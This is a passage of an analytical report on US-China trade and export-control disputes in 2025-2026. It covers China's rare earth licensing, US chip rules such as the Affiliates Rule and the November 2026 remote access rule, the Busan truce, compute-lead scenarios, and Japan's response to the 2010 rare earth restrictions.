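Some of this recovery would probably have come without a settlement. If MOFCOM took its full 45 working days to review an application filed on 7 April, its answer was due around 11 June, the week of the London talks. The American share of China's magnet exports is a better sign that politics mattered. It rose from about 4% in May to 11% in June, so shipments to the United States recovered much faster than shipments to other countries.

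The recovery was also uneven. In late June CLEPA said that approvals for European suppliers had risen from 25% of applications to 60%, but that cases with American end users were taking longer (Amann, Piovaccari, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *China’s rare earths are flowing again, but not freely*). Since April, the American company Dexter Magnetic Technologies, which has defence customers, had received five of the 180 licences it wanted, all five for civilian uses. A European official thought Beijing was approving the "bare minimum" needed to keep European factories open.

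### How the H20 came back

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023. The chip's total processing performance is about 2,400 under BIS's formula, half the main threshold. But its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. In July Nvidia said it would resume sales.

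Lv and Howe describe the resumption of Nvidia's H20 sales to China as part of the June agreement, as does CSIS. If they are right, Washington gave up a control on an AI chip partly to get magnets. However, the control had been in place for only three months, since April, and American limits on more powerful chips did not change.

Money also played a part. The administration let Nvidia sell the chip in exchange for 15% of the revenue, which the Egmont Institute takes as a sign that Trump would trade technology restrictions for cash. If the administration had reopened the market only because it needed magnets, it would have had no obvious reason to charge Nvidia. Nvidia wanted the sales, the Treasury would get a share, and the magnet shortage gave officials another reason to agree. It is hard to say which reason mattered most.

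Beijing then made little use of the concession it had won. By early October, Chinese customs officers were inspecting chip shipments at major ports to make sure that local companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Chinese officials may have wanted the right to buy the H20 more than the chip itself, or they may have changed their minds once Chinese alternatives looked good enough. Either way, China probably gained less computing power from the reversal than the reversal's place in the deal would suggest.

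### The Affiliates Rule

Bessent and Greer met Chinese negotiators again in Madrid on 14 and 15 September. Afterwards Bessent reportedly said the United States would not lift its existing technology restrictions but had promised no new ones. Two weeks later BIS issued the Affiliates Rule.

BIS explained the rule in the Federal Register (2025). Previously, its restrictions on a listed company did not apply to a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity unless BIS listed it too. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm abroad and buy through it until BIS noticed. The rule counted indirect ownership towards its 50% threshold and added listed companies' stakes together. If one listed company owned 30% of a joint venture and another owned 20%, the joint venture needed the same licences as its owners.

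Suppliers had to find out who owned their customers. BIS could penalise them for an illegal sale even if they hadn't known it was illegal. If they couldn't establish the ownership, they had to apply for a licence, find an exemption or resolve the doubt before shipping. A temporary licence from BIS allowed some transactions until 28 November, but most of the rule applied immediately.

Estimates of the rule's size differ widely because they count different things. Caixin (2025) estimated that the rule caught 20,000 Chinese companies, but BIS expected that suspending it for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. Many of the 20,000 companies presumably bought nothing that needed a licence, and many suppliers would have dropped a doubtful customer rather than apply for one. The rule could therefore disrupt far more trade than the number of applications suggests.

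MOFCOM condemned it about an hour after the announcement and promised "necessary measures".

### China's package of 9 October

MOFCOM announced those measures on the first working day after China's National Day holiday. Geopolitechs and the law firm Pillsbury describe six sets of export controls:

| Announcement | What would need a licence | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Synthetic diamond and other superhard materials | 8 November |
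| No. 56 | Equipment and chemicals for processing rare earths | 8 November |
| No. 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | 8 November |
| No. 58 | High-performance lithium batteries, their materials and the machines that make them | 8 November |
| No. 61 | Certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology | 1 December |
| No. 62 | Rare earth technology, and help from Chinese citizens to foreign producers | 9 October |

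Announcement 61 alarmed foreign companies most. Its text, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), set a content threshold of 0.1% of a product's value. Suppose a German factory makes a $500 motor whose magnets contain Chinese dysprosium. If the dysprosium is worth 50 cents or more, the factory would need a licence from Beijing to ship the motor to Ohio. Under the usual American de minimis rule, the controlled content would have to be worth more than $125.

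The threshold applied to specific goods: magnets made with samarium, terbium or dysprosium, certain materials for coating chips and other surfaces, and parts that contain them. MOFCOM was less clear about finished products. A sample declaration attached to the notice seemed to extend the rule to any usable product above the threshold, which might have included whole machines.

Under a separate provision, China claimed control over listed goods made abroad with its rare earth technology, regardless of how much Chinese material they contained. A magnet maker in Vietnam that used Australian ore could still need Beijing's permission to export if it used Chinese processing methods. This would have let China slow the factories that other countries hoped would replace its own.

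MOFCOM said it would generally refuse licences for foreign military users. It would decide case by case for anyone developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or chipmaking equipment and materials, and for AI research with potential military uses. Case-by-case review would have given Chinese officials a say over the supplies of nearly every advanced chip factory, though it would not have cut off TSMC. A person familiar with ASML said the Dutch toolmaker was preparing for disruption.

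Most likely, MOFCOM already had much of the package ready and the Affiliates Rule gave it a reason to act then. Officials could hardly have drafted six announcements, some with lists of individual alloys, in the ten days after the rule, because most of those days fell in a public holiday. China had also published the legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods a year earlier. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin saw the package as a response to the rule. Geopolitechs also lists other American actions that had angered Beijing since Madrid, including new fees on Chinese ships and the addition of 23 organisations in China to the Entity List on 12 September. With Trump and Xi due to meet within weeks, some of the package might have appeared even without the rule.

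### What the Busan truce suspended

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, three weeks after China announced its package. The White House published its account of their agreement as *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and a MOFCOM spokesperson gave China's account. The table combines both with the legal notices that followed.

| | United States | China |
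|---|---|---|
| Suspended for about a year | Affiliates Rule; port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping; 24 percentage points of reciprocal tariffs | The six announcements of 9 October; the general refusal to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; countermeasures on shipping |
| Other concessions | A cut of 10 percentage points in the tariffs linked to fentanyl | Purchases of American soybeans; suspension of retaliatory tariffs; an end to investigations of American chip companies |
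| Still in force | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools; the Entity List itself; the 10% reciprocal tariff | The April licences for seven rare earths and their magnets; licences for tungsten and four other metals; the ban on sales to American military users |

The two accounts differ most on the April licences. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It called this the "de facto removal" of every control China had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM mentioned neither general licences nor the April controls. A general licence normally covers many shipments, so a carmaker would not have to wait for approval of each delivery. But the licensing requirement remained, and Chinese officials could withdraw any general licence they granted.

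When Pillsbury reviewed the measures China had suspended, it found no announcement from MOFCOM about general licences. FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025) listed the April licensing system as active, with a presumption that China would refuse licences to American defence companies. So the truce removed the threat of wider controls and eased access to some metals, but left in place the system that had caused the spring shortage.

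Most of China's October package had not taken effect when MOFCOM suspended it on 7 November. Four of the six announcements were due to start the next day, and the 0.1% rule more than three weeks later. The US Affiliates Rule had been in force since 29 September, so in that narrow sense the United States gave up a working control while China gave up one that was mostly still a threat. Both sides suspended their measures rather than abolishing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the Affiliates Rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026, though the two governments later extended the truce to January 2027.

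### Was it a retreat?

The Wire China says that China's rare earth restrictions "forced Washington to delay" a major expansion of export controls. The best evidence for this is that BIS reversed itself for reasons other than a change in the security risk. In September it called the old rule "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security". Six weeks later it brought that rule back for a year, without claiming that listed companies had stopped using subsidiaries to evade controls. It said only that it would keep evaluating the question.

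MOFCOM made the exchange explicit by listing the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and the suspension of its own October controls in the same numbered item. The White House listed them separately, but it put mineral supplies near the top of what it had won. The United States published a control, China restricted minerals, and a suspension followed, all within 31 days. This is about as close to direct evidence of successful retaliation as governments can be expected to leave.

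Those who doubt that China forced a retreat can point out that Trump started the fight with tariffs. No new chip control preceded the April licences, so the spring shortage is weak evidence of what China would have done if Washington had tightened only its chip rules. This is a good reason not to attribute all the harm from the shortage to chip controls. The argument is weaker for October. By then the licensing system existed, and China answered a US export control with one of its own. Beijing may have built the system because of tariffs, but it could also use it against other US measures.

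A stronger objection is that the main chip controls survived. The White House account contains no concession on the AI chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, or on the equipment and memory controls of December 2024. China either did not ask for concessions on these or did not get them. If Beijing had been able to increase the pressure at every step until Washington gave in, it should have been able to win more than a pause in a one-month-old rule. It may have judged that a larger demand would wreck the deal. Trump had threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods before the meeting, so Beijing also had reason to settle.

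The hardest objection to answer is that Trump may have wanted a trade deal anyway. He got China to promise to buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. He also wanted an agreement on TikTok and action against fentanyl. Perhaps he would have suspended an obscure ownership rule for the soybeans alone. Hu suspected that Washington had issued the rule to create leverage for the next talks, which would mean it had planned to trade the rule away.

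Trump's wish for a trade deal cannot by itself explain why BIS issued the rule and then suspended it. He already wanted a deal in September, and Bessent had reportedly promised to hold back new technology restrictions, yet BIS issued the rule and suspended it only after China announced its package. Poor coordination might explain why BIS issued the rule, since the trade negotiators may not have known or cared what it was about to publish. China's response would then have forced the White House to choose between two policies that different officials had been pursuing at once, and it chose the trade deal.

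China's threat to mineral supplies probably led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule, with Trump's wish for a deal making the concession easier. This supports the claim that China can limit some new controls, but not the larger claim that it could make Washington dismantle the controls it already had.

### Which concessions touched AI chips

American concessions in 2025 varied greatly in how much they had to do with AI:

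| American concession | Bearing on AI chips |
|---|---|
| Licensed sales of the H20 | Direct: Chinese companies could again buy an American AI chip |
| An implied promise of no new controls | Potentially direct, depending on which rules officials held back |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Mostly indirect: subsidiaries could again buy many other American goods, including parts and tools |
| Renewed sales of chip-design software | Indirect: Chinese companies use it to design their own chips |
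| Renewed sales of ethane and aviation equipment | None |
| Lower tariffs and suspended shipping fees | None |

The Affiliates Rule mattered more for chipmaking than for sales of finished AI chips. A Chinese subsidiary of Huawei already needed a licence to buy a powerful Nvidia chip, because BIS restricted such chips for every buyer in China. The rule would also have required a licence for ordinary machine parts, which the subsidiary might otherwise have bought without one. Suspending the rule therefore meant that listed companies could again obtain parts for chip factories through their subsidiaries, while the performance thresholds on AI chips stayed the same.

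The promise implied in June could have mattered more than any concession the two governments announced, because it would have covered AI chip rules that nobody outside government had seen. Geopolitechs relays reports from some news outlets that the White House had told the Commerce Department to hold off on new measures while talks continued, but does not confirm them. Any freeze was incomplete, since BIS was still adding Chinese companies to the Entity List in September and then published the Affiliates Rule.

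## What happened when Washington tightened chip rules in 2026

For more than a year after the Busan truce, the United States issued no major new chip control against China and relaxed an old one. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its remote access rule. China threatened countermeasures the next day, but a week later it extended one of its concessions. The rule is a better test of whether fear of retaliation still deters Washington than the BIS packages of 2022 to 2024, because by November 2026 both governments had seen what a magnet shortage could do, which neither had when BIS issued those packages.

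### The truce year

President Trump announced in December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS began considering licences case by case in January 2026. Allowing H200 sales was a bigger concession than allowing H20 sales to resume in 2025, because an H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as an H20 by BIS's measure of total processing performance (TPP).

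China probably did not win this concession with minerals. The White House's account of the Busan truce did not mention AI chip sales, and Chinese officials have been ambivalent about buying American chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes Beijing as trying to do without them so that Chinese companies become self-reliant. Nvidia wanted the sales, and the US government stood to take a share of the proceeds. Fear of retaliation is a better explanation for why Washington did not issue other restrictions.

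The general pause that CSIS reported after Busan may have held up many routine Entity List additions as well as the occasional large rule. The United States had added 154 Chinese companies to the list in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Washington could have paused because it feared another magnet shortage, or because it had agreed to hold back in exchange for Chinese soybean purchases and was keeping its word.

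The pause had exceptions. On 31 May 2026, a little over two weeks after Trump's state visit to Beijing, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas units need licences for advanced chips, whichever country the units are in. Companies had some reason to be unsure about this. Morrison Foerster notes that when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier, it didn't make clear what happened to the parts that repeated its older guidance. Because BIS was restating a requirement it said already existed, it could close the gap without announcing a new control.

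In early June the Pentagon added dozens of Chinese organisations, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of "Chinese military companies". Being listed does not in itself stop a company from buying American chips, but MOFCOM responded on 22 June by barring exporters from shipping dual-use goods to ten American companies (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). Two of them, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are central to American plans to produce rare earths without China, and the US government owns a stake in each. The order also forbade anyone in a third country from passing Chinese dual-use goods to the ten companies. On the same day, China's finance ministry banned government agencies from buying the products of 46 American firms.

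Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, called the export restrictions one of the most significant escalations since Busan. Most of the analysts Kok interviewed were calmer. Chen Bo, of the National University of Singapore, thought the ten companies relied little on China, and American law already prevents Lockheed Martin and Raytheon from selling weapons to Beijing. China also did not target Nvidia. Their calmer view seems right, because the Ohio motor factory could still buy magnets under the same licences as before. But by choosing MP Materials, Beijing showed that it knew which companies would have to succeed before its threats became less effective. It also showed that it would respond to an American action during the truce, even one that restricted no exports.

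### The rule of 16 November

Until November, Chinese AI companies could legally rent chips that they could not buy. For example, an engineer in Hangzhou could train a model on a server in Malaysia without any chip entering China. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the legality of such rentals to a January 2009 BIS opinion that the export rules do not cover the sale of computing capacity through the cloud. BIS took the same view in 2014.

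Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by early August 2026 BIS was studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* suggested that officials could show industry a rule as soon as September. Officials filed the rule in mid-November.

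The evidence that lobbying slowed US action is clearer than the evidence that fear of losing minerals did, though that fear might have contributed. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce then put off listing Megaspeed for months, although Treasury Secretary Bessent and others wanted it to act. Bessent had led the trade talks with China, so if concern about magnets had been the main obstacle, he would have been the official most likely to share it.

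Two domestic events then strengthened calls in Washington for tighter measures, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. Within days Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the chip industry's best-known critic of export controls, resigned over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China. Two technology advisers to Trump doubted the allegation. BIS filed a new rule days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term.

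BIS still holds that renting out a chip is not an export, so it controls the delivery of chips to data centres instead. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply more than 12 million TPP of compute to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The owner of a data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later begins renting them to Chinese customers on that scale.

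If a Malaysian operator rents a Chinese AI company 400 H200s at each of two sites, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, well under the threshold. But Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads over a network. Counted together, the two sites supply about 12.6 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence. With Nvidia's newer B200, rated at about 36,000 TPP, the operator would cross the threshold at around 330 chips. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve.

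The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could spare much of the computing that Chinese retailers and video apps do abroad. It could also be hard to police, because the same chips can be switched from recommending videos to training a language model.

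The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to advanced chips even when no Chinese customer is involved, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export rules. BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to persuade foreign factories that their designs fall below the American limits.

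BIS gave data centres that already supplied Chinese companies on this scale 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule took effect on 19 November, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. The threat gives operators that hope to buy next year's chips a strong reason to comply, but an operator with a full building and no plans to expand might ignore it.

Ninety days may not be enough time for BIS to decide these applications. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56% said American export licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and a third reported more than 300 days. If BIS works no faster this time, many operators will reach February without an answer, and officials will have to decide whether to punish them. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS made contestable claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to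 Chinese companies, so some operators may have grounds to object.

The industry reacted well before any deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly warned customers in those countries that they could not fill existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans. Some of this may be temporary caution while lawyers read the rule. Still, if the reports are right, Washington cut the supply within three weeks by acting through companies that depend on American chips, before any foreign government had helped.

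The rule left Chinese companies other ways to access restricted chips. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. They also estimate from their supply-chain data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The new rule will presumably not stop smuggling unless BIS catches more smugglers.

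### A threat, then an extension

On 17 November, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures only "if the US persists" and asked Washington to settle the matter through talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The ministry complained that the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed. The White House's account of the Busan meeting included no promise about chip rules, but CSIS believes that American negotiators had at least implied in June 2025 that they would issue no new controls. Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen later in the week of MOFCOM's threat, and the rule stayed in force.

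On 23 November BIS went further, adding Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List and citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. One of the other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American suppliers can apply for licences to sell to the seven companies, but Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, expects BIS to refuse most applications.

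Because Washington had agreed at Busan to suspend the Affiliates Rule, BIS had to name Megaspeed units such as Malaysia's Speedmatrix individually in these listings. Under the rule, listing Megaspeed would have automatically covered any subsidiary in which it held at least half.

The day after Washington blacklisted a unit of one of China's largest technology companies, MOFCOM announced that it would keep its ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials suspended for two more months. The suspension had been due to end on 27 November, and the Straits Times points out that Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting it lapse, without announcing any new restriction. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737s, which helped to fulfil a pledge from the Trump–Xi summit in May.

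The two governments had agreed to prolong the truce before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule, so the extension was less generous than it looks. BIS filed the rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), on 5 November. Four days later MOFCOM prolonged its suspension of export bans on 16 American organisations and attributed this to the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). So on 24 November Beijing was probably deciding whether to go back on an existing arrangement rather than whether to offer a new favour.

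The truce's main parts now end in January, before the deadline for existing data centres:

| Date in 2027 | What ends or falls due | Whose measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | United States |
| 10 January | Pause on the rare earth controls of October 2025 | China |
| 10 January | Tariff relief | Both |
| About 10 January | Suspension of export bans on 16 American organisations | China |
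| 19 January | Public comments on the remote access rule | United States |
| 27 January | Suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China |
| 17 February | Licences for data centres already serving Chinese companies | United States |

Analysts said the extended suspension of China's minerals export ban roughly matched the timing of the truce, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The suspension expires on 27 January, which Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) confirms, and the truce expires 17 days earlier, on 10 January. The gap need not be deliberate, since adding two months to each of the old expiry dates would produce it. But if the truce collapsed on 10 January, Washington's Affiliates Rule would already have returned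 automatically, while China could still bring back its gallium ban.

Beijing had not carried out any countermeasure against the rule as of 25 November, according to The Straits Times, and on 2 December Rhodium Group still treated retaliation as a future concern. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 in Florida. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, expected to finish investigating Chinese manufacturing overcapacity by the end of the year, and the investigation could lead to new tariffs. If China retaliates in January, it may therefore be hard to tell whether it is responding to the chip rule or to tariffs.

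### Why Beijing held back

The June exchange is evidence against reading China's restraint in November as a sign that its threats have become weak. In June, MOFCOM restricted ten companies over a Pentagon list that affected Chinese AI much less than the November rule did. Reviving the gallium ban in November would also have been a poor way to retaliate, because it would mainly have raised prices, as it did in 2025, while putting the truce at risk. A new magnet shortage would hurt the United States far more, but it would almost certainly end the truce and bring back the Affiliates Rule and higher tariffs. China's decision not to start one in the first week is therefore weak evidence of how much harm it could still do.

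Zhou Mi, the researcher at a Chinese trade academy who had called the extension a show of goodwill, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted. "We do have many options," he said, and China's response would depend on the harm to its companies. That harm is still uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. Chinese companies will keep much of the rented compute if BIS approves most of the licences, but they could lose nearly all of it if BIS refuses them.

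Zhou's explanation fits a rule that leaves so much to case-by-case decisions, although an official researcher has good reason to talk about patience and options whatever his government intends. The explanation implies that China would respond if BIS started refusing licences in large numbers.

Xi's political calendar suggests that China will wait longer to retaliate. He is expected to seek a fourth term at a Communist Party congress in 2027 and is meanwhile occupied with a purge of senior officials. If he mainly wants to avoid disputes abroad until the congress, China should hold back for most of 2027 even if BIS is strict. But he had the same congress ahead of him in June, when MOFCOM restricted the ten American companies. The congress probably makes Beijing favor low-risk responses over dangerous ones, without stopping it from responding.

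Xi's relationship with Trump gives Chinese officials another reason to wait, since they can take a complaint to Trump before acting on it. Zhou said Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices", a position that lets Beijing criticise the rule without accusing Trump of breaking his word. Separating Trump from the agencies is less convincing for this rule than for the Affiliates Rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security credits the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which both work closely with the President.

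Huang's return to Nvidia probably had less to do with MOFCOM's extension than the timing suggests. After Trump lobbied for his return, the board reinstated him less than two weeks after he left, and MOFCOM announced the extension within about a day. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, called Huang's return "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believed in technology exports. But Wilder thought Beijing had probably already planned the extension and might only have announced it early to send Trump a message. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, denied that China was rewarding anyone and said it was keeping the AI dispute from spilling into the trade truce. The Straits Times found no evidence connecting Huang's return to the extension.

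Finally, Beijing may have minded the rule less because it applies in third countries. BIS took no chips away from anyone in China, and the first companies to lose business were data-centre operators in Southeast Asia and their American suppliers. China may have been content to let their governments complain first. But Chinese AI companies could lose the most, according to the forecast of rented compute, and Xinhua reported that the foreign ministry objected specifically to American interference in China's trade with other countries. At most, applying the rule in third countries gave Washington some time, because a Chinese company that loses rented servers abroad does not have to close a factory at home.

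The facts fit better with China waiting to see how BIS enforces the rule, and avoiding an early clash because of the calendar, than with a weak deterrent. Zhao writes that "Beijing retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further," which suggests that China may be trying to deter stricter controls. If so, the chance of retaliation was low for this rule but may be higher for the next one, and American officials can't treat what happened in November as proof that they are free to continue.

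Washington was also selective. On 5 November, BIS renewed its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, as it had promised in the truce. Eleven days later it filed a much larger control that the truce did not name. By late 2026, then, the truce protected particular Chinese gains from 2025 but no longer produced the general pause that CSIS had described.

### How much compute is at stake

To estimate how much enforcement could matter, Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. In its loose scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and sends Chinese demand for rented compute through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the government enforces the remote access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China.

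| American lead in compute | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose scenario | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict scenario | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For every 100 units of compute in the United States in 2027, Chinese companies would have about 14 in the loose scenario and 8 in the strict one. By 2030, they would have 20 in the loose scenario and 6 in the strict one if Chinese production grows slowly, or 33 and 20 if it grows quickly. American policy therefore matters most if Chinese production grows slowly.

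The American lead in 2030 is fivefold both under strict controls with fast Chinese production and under loose controls with slow production. Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that controls push China towards self-reliance faster. If strict enforcement caused the faster production, Washington would have risked retaliation without gaining a larger lead. Rhodium Group, however, expects Beijing to pursue self-reliance even if American policy stays muddled. If it is right, strict and loose controls should be compared at the same rate of Chinese production, and strict controls give the larger lead whether that rate is fast or slow.

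The value of a larger lead depends on how quickly AI develops. Rhodium Group organises the debate around recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think that full automation of this process could be months away and could give the leader a decisive advantage. They argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. For them, the gap in 2027 matters most, and a control could be justified even if it led to a severe magnet shortage. Huang's side expects AI to keep developing gradually, which would make a temporary lead worth much less and the risk of retaliation harder to justify.

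Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a "muddled path" between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of White House technology advisers will keep the government from committing to either. Policy in late 2026 already fits that description, since BIS considers licences to sell the H200 in China but restricts who may rent the same chip to Chinese companies in Malaysia.

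The November rule would also let Washington ease controls quietly if it feared retaliation. In 2025, BIS had to suspend the Affiliates Rule publicly to ease the pressure on China. It can now approve more data-centre licences, or let the February deadline pass without punishing anyone, without changing the rule in the Federal Register.

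## Whether new suppliers and stockpiles can replace Chinese materials

China's share of rare earth refining fell slightly in 2025 as plants in the United States and Malaysia raised their output, according to the International Energy Agency. For magnets, these plants mostly sell neodymium and praseodymium, two light rare earths. They still make very little of the heavy ones, dysprosium and terbium. Until they make more, cutting off heavy rare earths remains China's strongest way to retaliate against an American chip control, unless factories have stockpiled enough to wait.

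### From clay to magnet

Having rare earth deposits does not ensure a supply of magnets. Increasing production at Mountain Pass in California, the main American rare earth mine, would yield plenty of neodymium but hardly any dysprosium, because its ore contains mostly light rare earths. Yttrium, which tends to occur alongside the heavy ones, makes up only about 0.12% of the rare earths in that ore (Johnston, *Yttrium*, Geological Survey, 2026).

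Much of the world's dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Miners pump a leaching solution into a hillside and collect the liquid that drains out. This method is cheap but leaves acid and radioactive waste behind. China now depends on Myanmar for heavy rare earths, and *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson 2026), a paper for the London institute RUSI, calls this a strategic vulnerability.

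A refinery separates the rare earth elements into oxide powders. One plant turns the oxide into metal, another melts the metal with iron and boron and casts the alloy into thin strips, and a factory makes the strips into magnets. The factory can use less dysprosium by coating a nearly finished magnet with it and heating the magnet, so that the dysprosium seeps along the boundaries between the crystals, where it is most effective. Patents cover much of this technique. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for it, and that company's version reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese one.

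According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, rare earth capacity outside China is smallest at the last steps, turning oxide into metal and making magnets. Its table covers neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium.

| Stage | China's share in 2024 | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing producers expect to meet | Capacity outside China in 2035 if every announced project opens |
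|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | About 50% | Over 50,000 tonnes |
| Refining | 91% | About 25% | Under 40,000 tonnes |
| Metal, alloys and magnets | 94% of magnets | Well below 20% of magnets | About 18,000 tonnes |

If all these projects opened, metal and magnet plants outside China could use only about a third of what the mines produced. The rest would have to go to China or wait for plants that nobody has announced.

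A magnet factory outside China can also run short of heavy rare earths. Sanderson reports that China's exports of heavy rare earth oxides have fallen, especially to Japan and the United States. But China's magnet exports had recovered by summer 2025, so Beijing was supplying magnets to foreign carmakers while foreign magnet makers got less of the material they needed to compete.

### Japan after 2010

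On 7 September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Japan arrested the captain, and China's rare earth shipments to Japan stalled. At the time, Japan bought nearly 90% of its rare earths from China, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023).

Chinese officials denied ordering an embargo. The China scholar Iain Johnston doubted there had been one, because Japanese customs data showed no obvious pattern of falling shipments. The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes (2021), who interviewed Japanese officials and traders, think China did try to impose one. Japan needs so few tonnes of rare earths that one small ship carrying some smuggled material could have met much of its normal demand and hidden the cut-off in the data.

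The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, according to the research firm Adamas Intelligence. The rise began months before the collision, so the embargo can explain only part of it. China had also been cutting the quotas that limited its rare earth exports to every country.

Gholz and Hughes chose the episode as a best case for economic pressure, since one country dominated the supply and Japanese factories depended on it, but they found that Japan escaped most of the harm. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* recounts that Chinese rare earths continued to leave through neighbouring countries because Beijing could not police thousands of small miners. Japanese manufacturers also learned to use less. Hitachi Metals, for instance, developed magnets for electric motors that needed less dysprosium.

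Private stocks helped less than one might expect, because buyers who fear that a shortage will get worse tend to hoard, which worsens it immediately. The Japanese company Santoku kept a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet factories, which it could recycle when prices rose. During the crisis, its customers asked it to increase the store to two years' supply instead of using any. A government stockpile can avoid this problem if officials are willing to release material from it.

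*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, which also studies the 2010 restrictions, goes further and concludes that the restrictions prompted foreign manufacturers to develop new technology, which may have left their industries better off than before.

Japan's trade ministry also prepared a funding package worth a little over $1 billion. Terazawa, the official who compiled it, recalled critics complaining that he had asked for more than he needed, according to Khaleej Times (2026). The state minerals agency JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz backed Lynas, an Australian miner with a refinery in Malaysia. Japan also cut its total demand for rare earths to 30% below the 2010 level, according to the IEA.

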